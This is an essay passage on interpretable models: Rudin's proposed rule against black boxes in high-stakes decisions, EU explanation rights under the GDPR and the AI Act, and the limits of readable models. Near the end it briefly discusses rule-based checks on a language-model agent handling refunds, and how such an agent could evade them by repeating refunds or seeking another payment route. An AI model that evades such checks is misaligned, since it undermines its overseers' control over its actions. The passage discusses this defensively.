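Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold one anyway could be liable for something like false advertising. She also suggests a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The company would then have to at least try interpretable methods, and buyers could decide whether the black box's extra accuracy was worth the loss of transparency.

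One objection is that companies cannot easily charge for each prediction if customers can make it themselves with three published rules. Rudin agrees that this is a major obstacle. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and expects academics and charitable foundations to take on some of the work. She concedes that requiring interpretable models too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

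Interpretable models can cost more to build, because experts have to choose meaningful features and the search for a small model is hard. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. Her argument is stronger now than in 2018, because faster algorithms such as SPLIT have reduced the computing time. Rudin also acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts with the necessary training, a problem that faster algorithms have not solved.

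Some people defend keeping models secret because secrecy prevents gaming, in which people change their inputs to get a better result. Rudin answers that a model open to gaming was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, people can raise it only by becoming more creditworthy. Her argument works when the inputs cause the outcome, or when people cannot change them, like age. It works less well for fraud detection. If a tax office announced that it audits claims in round numbers, cheats would stop using round numbers. Secrecy is therefore much harder to justify for bail than for tax audits.

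The rule would be hard to enforce because someone has to decide whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A seller could make a half-hearted attempt to fit a small tree and report that it failed. Requiring an exact search would help, but the seller would still choose the features and the size limits. Regulators would also have to say how large a gap in accuracy counts, because measured accuracy varies by chance. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 80%, each model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

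The rule could still affect many systems. If Demirović and colleagues' 84 datasets had involved high-stakes decisions, the rule would have excluded the random forest in about half of them, because a small tree did about as well. The reporting duty seems the better starting point because it would produce evidence about how often black boxes are necessary. Rudin has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, but her experience covers only some fields.

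### What European law requires

EU law gives people rights to an explanation but does not generally require interpretable models. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court took this to cover both the method of calculation and the reasons for a result. Rudin objects that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. If it does not have to be, a company could keep its black box and provide a post-hoc explanation.

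The EU's AI Act adds a more explicit right to an explanation, and its current wording is on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and the administration of justice. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. A lender with a small tree could meet this standard by giving the applicant the shortened reason.

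It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 86, which contains this right, is not in the postponed sections, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates, which for Article 86 would be 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

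Older systems may remain exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. According to Legal 500, a system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly later, although different terms apply to systems for public authorities. A lender could therefore buy a black-box system in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting the rules, provided its design doesn't change significantly.

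The transparency duties that began on 2 August 2026 require companies to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that these duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. They have little to do with interpretable models, since a company can meet them while using a black box.

### When a readable model is still unsafe

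A policy can be readable and still pursue a badly chosen reward, like the one that kept agents punching monkeys in the game Kangaroo. Distilling a network into a tree can also copy the network's faults exactly. For example, Metis's first tree for Pensieve switched between settings in the same wasteful way as the original network.

Small models also fail when conditions change. Readers of Silva and colleagues' wildfire tree can predict that it will fail on fires that spread in another direction, but only if they know such fires are possible. Rudin and colleagues argue that users can troubleshoot an interpretable model in real time when the data change, which is much harder with a black box. That is plausible, but users can't tell from reading a model that the data have changed, so a hospital that buys new X-ray equipment still needs to monitor its error rates.

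Readability can also make people too confident. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a simple formula were worse at correcting its obvious mistake. This gives reason to doubt the Metis researchers' claim that operators could easily spot a rare mistaken interpretation because the interpretations are concise. A deployer should therefore test whether its staff know when to overrule the model, for example by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

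### How far this reaches to language models

No sparse tree can reproduce the behaviour of large language models, the most capable agents of 2026. A tree has one fixed answer per leaf, while a language model can write a new reply to almost any request. Even much smaller networks can be impossible to copy faithfully. The Metis researchers say that trees cannot do so for networks with internal memory, and they did not know whether their method would work for networks much deeper than those they tested, which had fewer than ten hidden layers.

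A language model can write a policy as a readable program, which then makes the decisions without the model's help, as in Ahmed and colleagues' Atari experiments. People can inspect such a program before using it, and it stays the same until someone changes it. But the evidence comes from games and simulated robots, where a simulator can score each attempt and a short list of numbers describes the state. It does not show that a program could replace an agent that answers email or repairs software.

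Readable rules could also check a language model's actions before they take effect, much as a shield overrides a neural network's unsafe actions. Suppose an agent that handles refunds has to submit each one as a form, and a rule list decides what happens next:

1. If the refund is larger than the price of the order, block it.
2. Else if it is over $500, send it to an employee.
3. Else pay it.

If this is the only way to make a payment, no single refund can exceed the price of the order, whatever the language model writes. But the agent could still refund the same order ten times, because the rules don't cover earlier payments. A developer can fix that by adding a field to the form. It is much harder to write a rule against misleading messages to customers, because another neural network would have to judge whether a message is misleading, and people couldn't read that network's reasoning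 as they can read a rule. The existing proofs for tree policies cover simple control tasks and a simulated drone, so they provide little evidence of how well such checks would contain an agent that can write its own code and look for another way to make the payment.

When a decision depends on a few facts, a language model could collect them and a decision tree could determine the outcome. A lender might use a language model to extract an applicant's income and debts from bank statements, then apply a published tree. This resembles Schwartz and colleagues' bird classifier, whose tree used features that a network had detected. The language model could still misread a statement, but the applicant could check the extracted income against their own records and show which branch of the tree applies to the correct figure.
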